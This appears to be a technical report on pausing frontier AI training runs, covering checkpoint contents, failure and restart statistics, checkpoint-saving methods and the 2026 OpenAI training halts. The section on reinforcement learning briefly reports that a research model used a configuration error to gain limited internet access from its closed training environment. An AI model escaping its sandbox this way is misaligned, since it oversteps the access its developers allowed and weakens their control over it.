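# Pausing a frontier AI training run: checkpoints, restarts and direct costs

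## What a training run is and what a pause stops

A training run is one continuous computing job that sets the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their day, run these jobs for weeks or months on thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). A pause is a deliberate halt by a developer that intends to resume training later. An interruption is an unplanned stop caused by a chip failure or a program crash.

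"Pause" can also mean a halt across the whole industry, which is a political proposal. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, in Nautilus, reports that in March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training its strongest systems for at least six months. In October 2026 a group of academics proposed a stop of about ten years, with chip makers switching to products that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. A developer that halts only its own training has a narrower set of problems, most of them practical. These became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI halted part of its training over safety in the summer and again in September.

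### How thousands of GPUs work on one model

Most of the computing in a typical language model's history goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. At every position in a passage the model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each token, a word or a piece of one). The training program compares this with the word that actually follows. The size of the error is the loss, which for language models is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word, averaged over all N positions:

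loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct word at position i)

If the model assigned the correct word a probability of one half, the loss at that position is about 0.69, and if it assigned one hundredth, the loss is about 4.6. Engineers watch the loss throughout a run because it falls slowly when the run is healthy, and a sudden rise is often the earliest sign of a problem.

The program then works backwards through the model from the loss to compute a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. An algorithm called the optimizer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most optimizers also keep running averages of earlier gradients, so each adjustment depends on the run's history as well as on the current text. One round of predicting, measuring and adjusting is called a step. A run is a very long series of steps, each starting from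 the weights the previous one produced.

No single GPU has enough memory for a frontier model, so developers split the work across many GPUs. *MoFa* (AIH Training Team, 2025), which presents a method for predicting how fast such jobs will run, lists the usual ways to do this. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different GPUs, which pass intermediate results from one to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the large tables of weights within a single layer. Data parallelism runs several complete copies of the model, each on its own group of GPUs and trained on different text. Large runs almost always combine several of these methods.

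The copies would drift apart if each learned only from its own text, so at the end of each step the groups exchange their gradients, add them up, and apply the same update to every copy. In this method, called synchronous training, all the GPUs must finish a step before any can start the next. A step runs only as fast as its slowest necessary participant and stops if one drops out, as Wang (2026) explains in *SCOUT*, a tool for locating faulty machines.

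If a single GPU fails halfway through a step, its neighbours in the pipeline are left waiting for its results. The groups holding other copies of the model finish processing their own text, then wait at the exchange of gradients. After a set time the software reports that the exchange has not completed, but the GPU that reports this may be a healthy one that was waiting. A person or program then has to find and replace the faulty part, restart the job on all the GPUs, and load the most recent checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and everything else the run needs to continue from a given step. The run repeats any steps it had made since that checkpoint, a loss that engineers call a rollback.

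The healthy GPUs have to restart as well, for two reasons. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual communication software fixes the list of participants when a job starts, so replacing one machine forces every machine to reconnect. The weights held on different GPUs must also come from the same training step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) notes that one GPU failure "may require a restart of the entire job".

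Newer designs can keep a run going when a part fails. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues built, only the group with the failed part goes offline, while the other groups continue training their copies of the model. When the failed group returns, it loads a checkpoint from the others and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed, after which it holds the same weights as they do. Most large systems, the researchers report, are still fully synchronous. A deliberate pause stops every group under either design, so the newer one helps much less with a pause than with a chip failure.

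A training run takes place on a cluster, a large set of GPUs connected by a fast network. The developer either owns the cluster or reserves it in advance from a cloud company, so it has committed the money before the run begins. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (2026) describes how engineers at Ai2, a research institute, judge their own cluster. They first look at availability, which is how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work. They then look at occupancy, which is the share of the available time that jobs fill. A pause doesn't change availability, because the hardware still works, but it lowers occupancy until the developer finds other work for the GPUs.

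### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train the model further to turn it from a text predictor into a useful assistant. The stage that matters most for pauses is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem. A checking program or another model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In 2024 the Llama Team still chose simpler methods instead, saying that RL algorithms tended to be less stable and harder to scale. By August 2026, RL runs were large enough that OpenAI singled out its "largest planned frontier RL run" as one to hold back.

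RL also raises safety problems that pretraining mostly does not. In pretraining a model only predicts existing text, but in RL it acts, often by writing and running code inside a closed test environment, and a capable model may find a way out. OpenAI halted its most capable models' training in September 2026 after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had a similar reason for the summer halt. It wanted better isolation, network controls and monitoring around its training, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), its post about the safeguards for a new model called Astra.

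### What developers stop when they pause

In the simplest kind of pause, engineers stop one training run and later continue it from a checkpoint. They also do this deliberately in ordinary work. The Llama Team counted planned stops for firmware upgrades and for changes to the configuration or training data, and the AIH Training Team mentions people stepping in to tune settings or move machines to another job. A safety pause of a single run starts the same way but usually lasts longer, and the developer may want to change something about the run before continuing it.

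A developer can also halt one kind of training wherever it is in progress. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Such a pause may stop any number of runs, each with its own saved state. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, so the company could move GPUs and staff from the paused runs to that work.

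Delaying a run that has not started interrupts no training. The developer has only a starting model and a plan, so there is no half-trained state to restore, and the technical risks of stopping and restarting do not arise. The schedule still slips, and the developer may have a cluster standing ready.

When a developer holds back a finished model, training is already over, and the GPUs are free for the next project. The company gives up the income and attention that a release would have brought. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because a delayed release does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the company. That seems right as long as the developer keeps building in the meantime. OpenAI delayed parts of both Astra's development and its release, so the two kinds of delay can overlap.

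People often confuse these cases, and the OpenAI episode is an example. 80,000 Hours, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), wrote that the company had "paused its biggest training run for a few weeks". The trade outlet SiliconANGLE described the largest planned run as one that researchers "are working on". OpenAI itself described two separate measures: a two-week halt to one kind of training, and a longer hold on certain larger RL runs for future versions of Astra. In August it called the biggest of these runs "planned", which suggests that it had not begun. But on 1 September OpenAI said that it had "restarted" a large RL run that was "previously paused", which suggests that the run had begun. Outsiders cannot tell from these two statements which is true. If the run had not started, the fact that it went ahead on 28 August is not evidence that a half-finished RL run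 can survive a long pause.

### Getting back the state, the model and the time

To call a pause reversible is to make several claims at once, and they need separate answers.

Restarting a paused run depends partly on whether the developer can restore the saved state. The files must be complete, and the machines and software that load them must be able to use them, which is less certain after weeks of changes to both. The saved state must also be free of errors. Wang describes a fault called silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. If the wrong number affects the weights, the run will save a damaged model in a checkpoint that can still load normally.

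A resumed run should not be expected to give exactly the same model, since even an uninterrupted run would not give exactly the same weights twice. Salpekar and colleagues did get equivalent checkpoints from repeated runs, in order to catch faulty machines. To do this, they trained on single servers, used the same data at every step, and switched off several optimisations that make the arithmetic vary. A more useful test is whether the loss carries on from where it was, and whether the finished model performs as well as it would have without the stop. The second part is open to dispute because nobody has the uninterrupted model to compare with. In a safety pause, the developer may not want the same result. OpenAI used its halt to strengthen its alignment training, the part meant to keep a model within the limits its developer sets, and a model trained under changed conditions ought to behave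 differently.

A pause also takes time, which restoring a checkpoint can't recover. A developer might make up some of the delay by adding GPUs or shortening a later stage, and research done during the halt may speed up the work that follows. The pause might instead delay later work. Liu (2026), in the Chinese-language *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected new models soon but that the halt would affect later releases.

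### Is a pause cheap or expensive?

The argument for a cheap pause is that large runs already stop and restart often, and engineers build their systems to handle it. The AIH Training Team treats saving and resuming as the basic remedy for every kind of stop, including human intervention. NVIDIA's *Best Practices*, a guide to its Run:ai scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to GPUs), explains that the scheduler may pause a running job, lend its GPUs to more urgent work and resume it automatically once GPUs are available. Unlike a breakdown, a deliberate stop lets the operator save a checkpoint just beforehand and lose almost no progress. On this view, a pause adds one more restart to a run that has already had many.

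Those who think a pause is expensive point to idle GPUs and lost ground to competitors. Wang notes that while a synchronous job waits, its reserved GPUs keep accumulating GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour) without completing any steps. Wang is writing about breakdowns, but the same calculation applies to an intentional wait. 80,000 Hours, which called OpenAI's halt "an expensive decision", says that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. It estimates that if OpenAI paused for a month, its competitors would get about a month ahead, and further ahead if a rival's AI systems had taken over research.

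Both arguments are weaker than they sound. The view that pausing is cheap rests mostly on experience with pretraining and with stops that engineers were trying to end as quickly as they could, which is weak evidence about RL or a halt of several weeks. The claim that a pause delays a company month for month applies to one that stops everything, which OpenAI did not do. OpenAI's statement, quoted by Fortune, that it "incurred great cost" covers the engineering of new safeguards as well as the halt itself. Rivals also don't all gain equally from a delay. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from the models that American companies release, so a model that stays unreleased also leaves them with less to learn from.

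Both views can also be right about the same pause because they concern partly different things: one is about the saved run, and the other is about the machines and the calendar. They conflict over what the GPUs do during the pause. NVIDIA's scheduler pauses a job because more urgent work is waiting for the machines. Stopping a run for safety doesn't mean that such work is waiting, and if the run filled most of the cluster, the developer may have nothing else that large ready to run.

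## How often large runs already stop, and why

The cost of a pause depends partly on how closely it resembles the stops that large runs already go through. A few developers have published counts of these stops, with their causes and the time lost. Meta's record for Llama 3, its 2024 family of models, is among the most detailed, and engineers elsewhere still quote it, sometimes inaccurately.

### The Llama 3 record

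Meta's Llama Team trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 16,384 GPUs. In a 54-day stretch of pretraining the team counted 466 interruptions. It planned 47 of them, for maintenance or for changes that operators wanted to make, and did not expect the other 419. The average gap follows directly:

mean time between interruptions = 54 × 24 hours ÷ 466 ≈ 2.8 hours

Unexpected stops alone occurred once every 3.1 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.78 hours as the interval between hardware failures on Meta's machines, but that is the interval between stops of every kind. The Llama Team attributed about 78% of its unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, which is roughly 327 stops, or one every four hours.

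The team attributed 58.7% of the unexpected stops to GPUs, although its own counts (268 of 419) give 64%. Software bugs caused 54 stops, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned maintenance of individual machines 32.

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time that a run spends on steps that count towards the final model. The Llama Team achieved more than 90% over 54 days, so all delays together took less than 5.4 days. Spread over 466 interruptions, that is an average of less than 17 minutes each for the whole recovery, including repeated steps, though some stops may have lasted hours. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times.

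The planned stops matter most for a pause. The Llama Team wrote that automated maintenance interrupted training at least once a day. It counted slightly fewer planned stops than that, 47 in 54 days including those made by operators, perhaps because it classed some maintenance stops as unexpected. One of the largest runs of its time therefore stopped on purpose almost daily and still lost less than a tenth of its training time.

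### Earlier runs

Runs before Llama 3 were smaller and stopped more often for their size. *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on faster checkpoint saving, summarises the training history of OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022. Training lasted 33 days on 992 GPUs and needed more than 105 restarts, or about one every seven and a half hours. The causes included overheating, power cuts, communication errors and corrupted checkpoints. The longest stretch without a stop was 2.8 days.

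The OPT team published its logbook, as did BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the BLOOM model over three and a half months. Engineers at both projects complained about being on call to restart the run. Google took a more automated approach with PaLM, another 2022 model. According to Zhang and colleagues, PaLM's training program copied the state of the run into memory every ten minutes and saved it in full less often.

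*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of work, from March to August 2023, on two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory with a total of 4,704 GPUs. Faults in the machines, network and storage caused only 11% of the job failures, but the affected jobs had used over 82% of the GPU time. Many of the other failed jobs were small and crashed within minutes because of a programming mistake.

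Restart times on the two clusters varied widely. After 54 failures of the links between GPUs, the median wait was about 12 seconds, but the average was 96 minutes. After 12 network errors, the median was 7 minutes and the average was nearly ten hours, so the slower six restarts must have taken almost 20 hours on average. Developers at the laboratory usually restarted failed jobs themselves, so some of the long waits were probably due to the time it took someone to respond.

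The laboratory also compared two of its own large runs from the spring of 2023. In the first, which trained a model with 104 billion weights, engineers lost substantial progress each time they went back to a checkpoint. In the second, a month later, they trained a model with 123 billion weights, saved more often and added an orderly exit, which stores the current state before the job ends. This run lost much less progress to rollbacks. Of the two changes, the orderly exit is the one that applies directly to a pause.

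### Records from 2025 and 2026

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has since automated much of this work. Its earlier system, MegaScale, could detect a stuck job from a sharp drop in network traffic, but engineers still had to find the cause. Wan and colleagues describe a newer system, ByteRobust, which checks the machines, removes suspect ones and restarts the job. One job on 9,600 GPUs reached up to 97% effective training time over three months, which is equivalent to losing a little under three days.

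Ordinary faults under ByteRobust take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Difficult ones take far longer, and Wan and colleagues describe a stuck job that took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose and a GPU producing wrong numbers that took more than eight hours of testing to find. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine flagged by live monitoring resolved about a third of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and undoing a recent code change resolved 9%.

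Meta's figures have improved too. Salpekar and colleagues report a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 95% to 97% effective training time and 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the job stopped about every 2.6 hours, roughly as often as Llama 3 did on half as many GPUs. Faulty GPU computation had been the leading cause, but it fell to 7.4% of stops after Meta's engineers worked on it and began removing malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. GPU memory faults then became the leading cause, at 22.9%.

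At the small end, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports on pretraining with 504 GPUs. For 23 runs that ended abnormally, the engineers measured the time between the last checkpoint and the end of the run. Each run lost an average of 0.98 hours of training, or about 22.6 hours in all.

| Run | GPUs | Period | Stops | Average time between stops | GPU-hours per stop | Effective training time | Source |
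|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 33 days | over 105 | 7.5 hours | 7,500 | – | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 54 days | 466 | 2.8 hours | 46,000 | over 90% | Llama Team |
| ByteDance, smaller job | 1,000 | 10 days | 28 | 8.6 hours | 8,600 | – | Wan and colleagues |
| ByteDance, large job | 9,600 | 3 months | – | – | – | up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
| Meta | about 32,000 | – | 678, unexpected only | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
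| Meta | about 100,000 | – | – | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 44% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Pretraining on 504 GPUs | 504 | – | 23 | 56 hours | 28,000 | – | *From Detection to Recovery* |

The GPU-hours per stop column multiplies the number of GPUs by the average time between stops, which makes runs of different sizes easier to compare. The comparison is rough because the accounts count different kinds of stops. For example, the Llama 3 and ByteDance figures include stops that engineers chose to make, while Meta's figure for 32,000 GPUs excludes them.

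Some published figures don't belong in the table. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports an average of four days between hardware failures during TeleChat2's pretraining, weekly uptime above 99%, and one session that ran for 288 hours without a break. Uptime measures whether the cluster was available, and a cluster can be available while a run is restarting or repeating lost steps.

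### Size and the rate of failure

More GPUs mean more parts that can fail, and in synchronous training one failure stops the whole run. *SPARe* (2026), a paper about training on more than 100,000 GPUs, cites measurements showing that, for jobs using more than 32 GPUs, doubling the number of GPUs halved the time between failures.

GPU-hours per stop vary by a factor of eleven across the table, so that rule does not hold across companies and years. Some of the variation comes from different ways of counting, but the age of the hardware and the work engineers put into it evidently matter too. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs, which is near the bottom of the table's range in GPU-hours per stop. If stops rose in strict proportion to the number of GPUs, Llama 3, on sixteen times as many, would have stopped every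 half hour, but it actually stopped about every three hours.

The time lost depends on the length of each stop as well as on the gap between them:

share of time lost ≈ time lost per stop ÷ time between stops

Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs stopped every 2.6 hours and lost 3% to 5% of its time, or about five to eight minutes per stop. At about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues put the gap between stops at 18 minutes and the recovery at up to 10, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their fault-tolerant design, in which the healthy groups of GPUs keep training without the failed one, raised that to 80%.

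The 18-minute figure needs some caution. The researchers call it an estimate in one passage and production data in another. Scaling up the failure rate from their own 32,000-GPU run in proportion would give far fewer stops, about one every 50 minutes. Other projections for this size are similar to the 18-minute figure, though. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) quotes an expected failure every 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes, on 131,072 GPUs. It calculates that even an 88-second recovery, which was measured on only 64 GPUs, would then use up about a tenth of the time.

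Engineers restart runs of this size dozens of times a day, so the procedure needed to resume after a deliberate pause is well practised. But each run depends on a great deal of equipment working at once, and a developer that stops one for weeks has to get all of that equipment working together again.

### Loss spikes

Training can go wrong even when the machines work. In a loss spike, the loss rises suddenly after a period of normal decline, and the run does not recover for some time. The program may keep running without an error message, so a person or a monitoring program has to detect the problem. ByteRobust, for example, treats a fivefold jump in either the loss or the overall size of the gradients as a sign of a fault.

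A spike can occur when a batch of unusual text, a bug in the code, or a setting that moves the weights too far at each step produces very large gradients. A faulty chip can also cause one. Salpekar and colleagues traced one case to 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion in the model, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. They attribute 37 of their 678 interruptions to numerical faults and traced all 37 to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days, though the run may not have been stopped the whole time.

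Engineers usually respond to a loss spike by rolling back the run. The latest checkpoint is normally sound after a hardware failure, but after a loss spike it may already contain the damage, so engineers have to return to one from before the problem began and lose more steps. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, the training system chose an earlier healthy checkpoint and then skipped the batches of data that came next, so that the model would not train on the same text again.

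Engineers can also change the settings before they continue. They may lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. They may also use gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient so that no single batch can have a large effect. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes using gradient clipping for the largest model in the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's Salamandra family. The team set a strict limit for the first 20,000 steps and relaxed it gradually until step 50,000. A training program can also check each step automatically and discard any update that is far outside the normal range, which loses one step and needs no restart.

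Spikes cause much more trouble in some runs than in others. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of instability as unpredictable and impossible to prevent reliably, and list PaLM, BLOOM and OPT-175B among the models it affected. The Llama Team, by contrast, observed few spikes and never had to intervene to correct a diverging run. It started with smaller batches of text and enlarged them later, partly to keep early training stable.

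A rollback after a loss spike resembles a safety pause more than a hardware failure does. Engineers stop a run that could have continued because they don't like what it is doing, change something, and resume from a state they trust. OpenAI's summer halt followed the same pattern. However, a loss spike shows up on a graph, and engineers can see within hours of restarting whether the loss is falling again, while it is much harder to tell whether a model has become safer to train.

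### Stops that engineers plan

It is not unusual for engineers to stop a training run on purpose, as they did with Llama 3. Wan and colleagues counted incidents across 778,135 language-model training jobs over three months at ByteDance and found that 17.3% of the incidents were manual restarts by engineers to change code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, some ending because of faults and others because engineers wanted to adjust the training.

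The timing of such stops greatly affects how much progress is lost. In the training on 504 GPUs, stops that operators made shortly after a checkpoint lost only three to six minutes of progress, while unexpected failures late in the interval between checkpoints lost two to three hours. ByteDance's ByteRobust system holds non-urgent code changes until the next failure and applies them during the restart. If nothing fails within a set period, such as 24 hours, the system stops the run and applies the changes anyway.

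ByteDance also uses planned restarts to check for errors. Engineers sometimes go back several steps, rerun them with the new code, and compare the loss with the first attempt, expecting the two curves to match exactly. This standard is stricter than most people would apply to a resumed run, and the test covers only a short stretch of training, but it would also be useful after a long pause.

Some planned stops come from time limits set by the computer's owner. Many research groups share each public supercomputer, so its operators usually limit how long one job may run. A training run that needs months then has to proceed as a chain of jobs, each loading the checkpoint the previous job saved. Researchers can set up the chain in advance by telling the scheduler to start each job when the one before it ends.

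The Salamandra team used chained jobs of this kind on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, partly to reduce the work of restarting. When an error broke the run, someone had to submit a new job by hand. The machine was not open to everyone at first, but once other users arrived, every new job had to wait in a queue until enough servers were free. Training of the largest model also switched between 2,048 and 512 GPUs according to demand. The team estimated that this model would need about 215 days of training.

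This is the closest of these cases to a real pause, because the team gave up its machines between jobs and could not be sure when it would get them back. It also shows that a run can continue on a quarter of the GPUs. A commercial developer might use the same method to slow a run without stopping it, although training would then take roughly four times as long.

### Where the record runs out

Most of the stops in these accounts were much shorter than the pauses of 2026. The average Llama 3 stop took at most 17 minutes. A two-week halt is about 1,200 times as long, and more than twice as long as all 466 Llama 3 interruptions combined. Even the slowest restarts at Shanghai AI Laboratory took about a day. Engineers rarely have reason to replace the software during a stop that short, and few of them will have moved to other projects.

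The machines usually stay in place as well. Lao and colleagues note that operators keep spare servers ready so that a job can resume quickly, and that Llama 3 trained on 16,000 GPUs within a cluster of 24,000. Keeping spares is expensive, and it makes sense only because the operator expects the run to continue within minutes. A developer that pauses for weeks will want to use the GPUs for something else, and will then have to reclaim them to resume the run.

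Published figures probably overstate how well a developer can expect a large run to go. Companies are more likely to write about runs that finished and systems that worked, and phrases such as "up to 97%" give the best result rather than the typical one. Lao and colleagues cite a Meta measurement in which effective training time fell to 60% for a job on 8,192 GPUs, half as many as in the Llama 3 run that exceeded 90%.

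None of these accounts comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and almost all of them concern pretraining rather than RL.

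## Saving a run's state: what, how often and at what cost

Engineers can restart a run after any of these stops because the training program has saved a recent checkpoint. A pause relies on the same files, but it lasts longer and may involve a change of machines, so anything missing from the files is more likely to cause trouble.

### What a checkpoint must hold

A pretraining checkpoint has to hold the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the step count, the run's position in its training data, and the state of the random-number generator.

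A checkpoint must include the model's weights, because without them training has to start over. Large runs usually keep two copies of the weights. The GPUs do most of their arithmetic on a rounded 16-bit copy, which is faster and takes less memory, while the optimizer updates a more precise 32-bit copy. A single update is often too small to change the 16-bit number, so the 32-bit copy is the one to save.

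The running averages are easier to overlook. Most developers use an optimizer called Adam or a close relative of it. For each weight, Adam keeps an average of recent gradients (m) and an average of their squares (v). With its default settings and a new gradient g, one step works like this, leaving out a correction that matters only early in a run:

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × g²

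change in weight = −learning rate × m ÷ √v

In an established run, m ÷ √v is usually well below 1, because gradients from different batches of text partly cancel out in m but not in v. If a restart sets both averages to zero, the first step gives 0.1g ÷ √(0.001g²), which is about 3.2 in size for every weight, however small its gradient. Every weight then moves by more than three times the learning rate on the evidence of one batch, which could easily cause a loss spike. Engineers could soften the jump by restarting with a very low learning rate, but training would be slow for a while. They cannot simply recompute the averages, because each Adam step depends on the averages left by all the earlier steps, as Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TierCheck*, which describes a system for storing checkpoints.

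The step count matters because the program uses it to find the current learning rate, which changes on a schedule. Developers typically raise the rate over the first few thousand steps and then lower it for the rest of the run. A program that lost the count would restart the schedule and climb back to the highest learning rate at a stage when the model needs small adjustments, which would undo some of what the model had learned. Other settings can also depend on the step count, such as the Salamandra team's limit on the size of the gradient.

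If a checkpoint omits the run's position in the data, the restarted run goes back to the first documents. Reflection AI pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), the run recovered from failures 103 times in about three weeks. Without a saved position, the model would have trained on the opening text again after each recovery and might never have reached the end of the data. Developers shuffle the text beforehand, so the saved position is useful only if the program can also reproduce the shuffled order.

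Losing the random-number state does the least harm. Training programs use random numbers to shuffle data and, in some models, to switch off parts of the network during training. A run that resumes with different random numbers should learn about as well, but it will no longer repeat earlier steps exactly, which spoils the kind of comparison that ByteDance's engineers make after a restart. Saving the state may not ensure exact repetition if the hardware changes. Reflection's engineers found that PyTorch, which most developers use to build their training programs, can produce different random numbers from the same seed on different generations of hardware.

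RL runs have further state to save, such as unfinished attempts at tasks. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the training state and the position in the data as the essentials for recovering the part of an RL system that updates the weights, the same as for pretraining.

### How large it is and how long it takes to write

Each weight needs 4 bytes for its 32-bit value and 4 for each of the two averages. For the largest Llama 3 model:

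405 billion weights × 12 bytes ≈ 4.9 terabytes (TB)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 gigabytes (GB) for a model with 70 billion weights, which is also 12 bytes per weight. Han and colleagues count 14 because they include the 16-bit copy, which a program can recreate by rounding. Real files can be larger. Beam has 501.3 billion weights, and its pretraining checkpoint took up 7.7 TB, or a little over 15 bytes per weight. Its RL checkpoint was nearly twice as large.

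The time to write 4.9 TB depends almost entirely on the storage. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 GPUs belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on which each server can write more than 10 GB per second. One server would need about seven and a half minutes. In practice, every server writes the part of the model that its own GPUs hold. If 100 servers wrote at once, they would finish in under five seconds, as long as the storage system could take in a terabyte per second.

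Poor storage can be about 200 times slower than the storage in a single Fire-Flyer server. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes network storage that accepted about 50 megabytes per second, so a 152 GB model took around 50 minutes to write. At that speed, the Llama 3 checkpoint would take 27 hours. A developer planning a pause should therefore measure its storage's write speed beforehand.

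### Ways of saving

The simplest method is to halt training at the end of a step until every GPU has written its share of the state to storage. This guarantees that all the pieces come from the same step, but it can be slow. The same guide records a save that blocked a run for about 770 seconds, even though each GPU was writing only its own share. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes a family of models for robots and other physical systems, compares halting with saving in the background, at intervals of 30 minutes. Background saving cut total training time by 4% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger, which implies that each halt had lasted between one and three minutes.

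In background saving, the GPUs first copy their state into the server's main memory, and training continues while another program writes the copy to storage. Training has to wait at most for the first copy, which can overlap with the next step because the weights do not change until the optimizer updates them at the end of the step. Reflection's engineers saved Beam this way. They also ran the writing program separately from the training job, so that a checkpoint already in main memory would still reach storage if the job crashed.

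The method needs careful engineering. In a large run each GPU may hold many separate pieces of the model and its averages, and copying them one after another can take longer than a blocking save, according to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on saving large models. Also, until the writing finishes, the newest checkpoint exists only in the memory of the machines that made it. If one of them fails before then, the whole run has to go back to the previous checkpoint.

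A program can narrow that gap by also sending each server's copy to the main memory of another server. When one server fails, its replacement fetches the missing part from the other server, which is usually faster than reading it from shared storage. A power cut that takes out both servers destroys both copies. Copies in memory are also useless in a long pause, because the developer will probably restart the machines or give them to other work.

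#### DeepSeek's five-minute saves

DeepSeek uses background saving on Fire-Flyer. The program copies the weights and optimizer state to main memory, divides them into chunks and writes them to a high-speed storage system that the company built. It typically saves every five minutes, and each save takes a few seconds. An and colleagues write that a hardware failure loses only the last five minutes of progress. That is roughly the worst case, and the average loss would be about half as much. They say the saves do not affect training, but give no separate measurement of any slowdown.

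#### TierCheck

TierCheck, a system from Han and colleagues, combines several of these methods and recovers from the nearest copy that survives a failure. It uses the server's own memory after a program crash, a neighbouring server's memory after the loss of a server, and remote storage after a power failure across a whole rack.

A full checkpoint is too large to send to all three places at every step, so in most of the tests the program made one every 50 steps. In between, it saved only compressed gradients, which for big tables of weights meant keeping about the largest 1% of the values. To recover, it loads the last full checkpoint and applies the saved gradients in order.

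A model with 20 billion weights took about 9 seconds to recover from a simulated program crash, 18 from the loss of a server and 24 to 26 from a rack failure. Three earlier systems took between 33 and 64 seconds. Saving gradients at every step made each step 11% to 15% longer for a model with 40 billion weights, so a developer would probably save less often in practice.

These tests used 16 GPUs in four servers. Han and colleagues argue that this is a harder test than a large cluster, because each GPU has to save a bigger share of the model. That is reasonable for copying speed, but thousands of servers would also have to agree on which checkpoint to load. The recovered model only approximates the one that crashed, because the program discards most of the gradient values. In a trial on a model of just 124 million weights, with a crash about every 3,000 steps, the final loss was slightly lower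 than without crashes. Nobody has shown the same for a frontier run. An operator planning a pause can avoid the approximation by saving a full checkpoint.

#### GoCkpt

Saving in the background still delays training while the state is copied from GPU to main memory. To reduce this delay, Zhang and colleagues' system, GoCkpt, copies one part of the state during each of several steps. Because the parts come from different steps, GoCkpt also copies the gradients, which the server's CPUs use to bring the older parts up to date. A gradient takes 2 bytes per weight and the state takes 12, so this delays training less than copying everything at once. Zhang and colleagues calculated that spreading the copy over more than about seven steps would bring no further benefit, because GoCkpt would have to copy too many gradients.

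The researchers tested GoCkpt on a single GPU with a model of about one billion weights. Blocking saves with DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, took up to 36.8 seconds. A well-tuned background save delayed training by 1.3 seconds, and the faster version of GoCkpt delayed it by less than 0.2. The researchers then simulated a crash every ten minutes, with each method saving at about its best interval. Training was 93% faster with GoCkpt than with DeepSpeed, but only about 5% faster than with the tuned background save, so most of the benefit came simply from saving in the background. The largest test used four GPUs and a model of 8 billion weights, about a fiftieth of the size of the largest Llama 3 model.

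### How often to save

If a program saves very often, it wastes time on saving. If it saves rarely, the run has to repeat more work after each failure. Let C be the time that a save blocks training, T the training time between saves, and M the mean time between interruptions. Saving takes up a share C ÷ T of the run. An interruption falls, on average, halfway between two saves, so once in every M the run repeats T ÷ 2 of work. Adding the two losses gives:

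share of time lost ≈ C ÷ T + T ÷ (2M)

The first part shrinks as T grows and the second part grows. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where −C ÷ T² + 1 ÷ (2M) = 0. Solving for T gives the best interval:

T = √(2 × C × M)

Substituting this interval into the first formula gives a minimum loss of √(2C ÷ M). The computer scientist John Young published the rule in 1974. Zhang and colleagues derive the same result for language models. They also count the time to load a checkpoint after each failure, which adds to the loss but doesn't change the best interval.

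For example, suppose each save blocks training for 30 seconds and the run stops every 2.8 hours (10,080 seconds), as Llama 3's did. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 10,080), or about 778 seconds (13 minutes). Saving then takes 3.9% of the time and repeating lost work takes another 3.9%, for a total of roughly 8%, not counting time spent restarting.

Saving twice or half as often as the rule recommends raises the loss in this example only from 7.7% to 9.6%. The time per save matters more than the exact interval, as the table shows for the same rate of interruptions.

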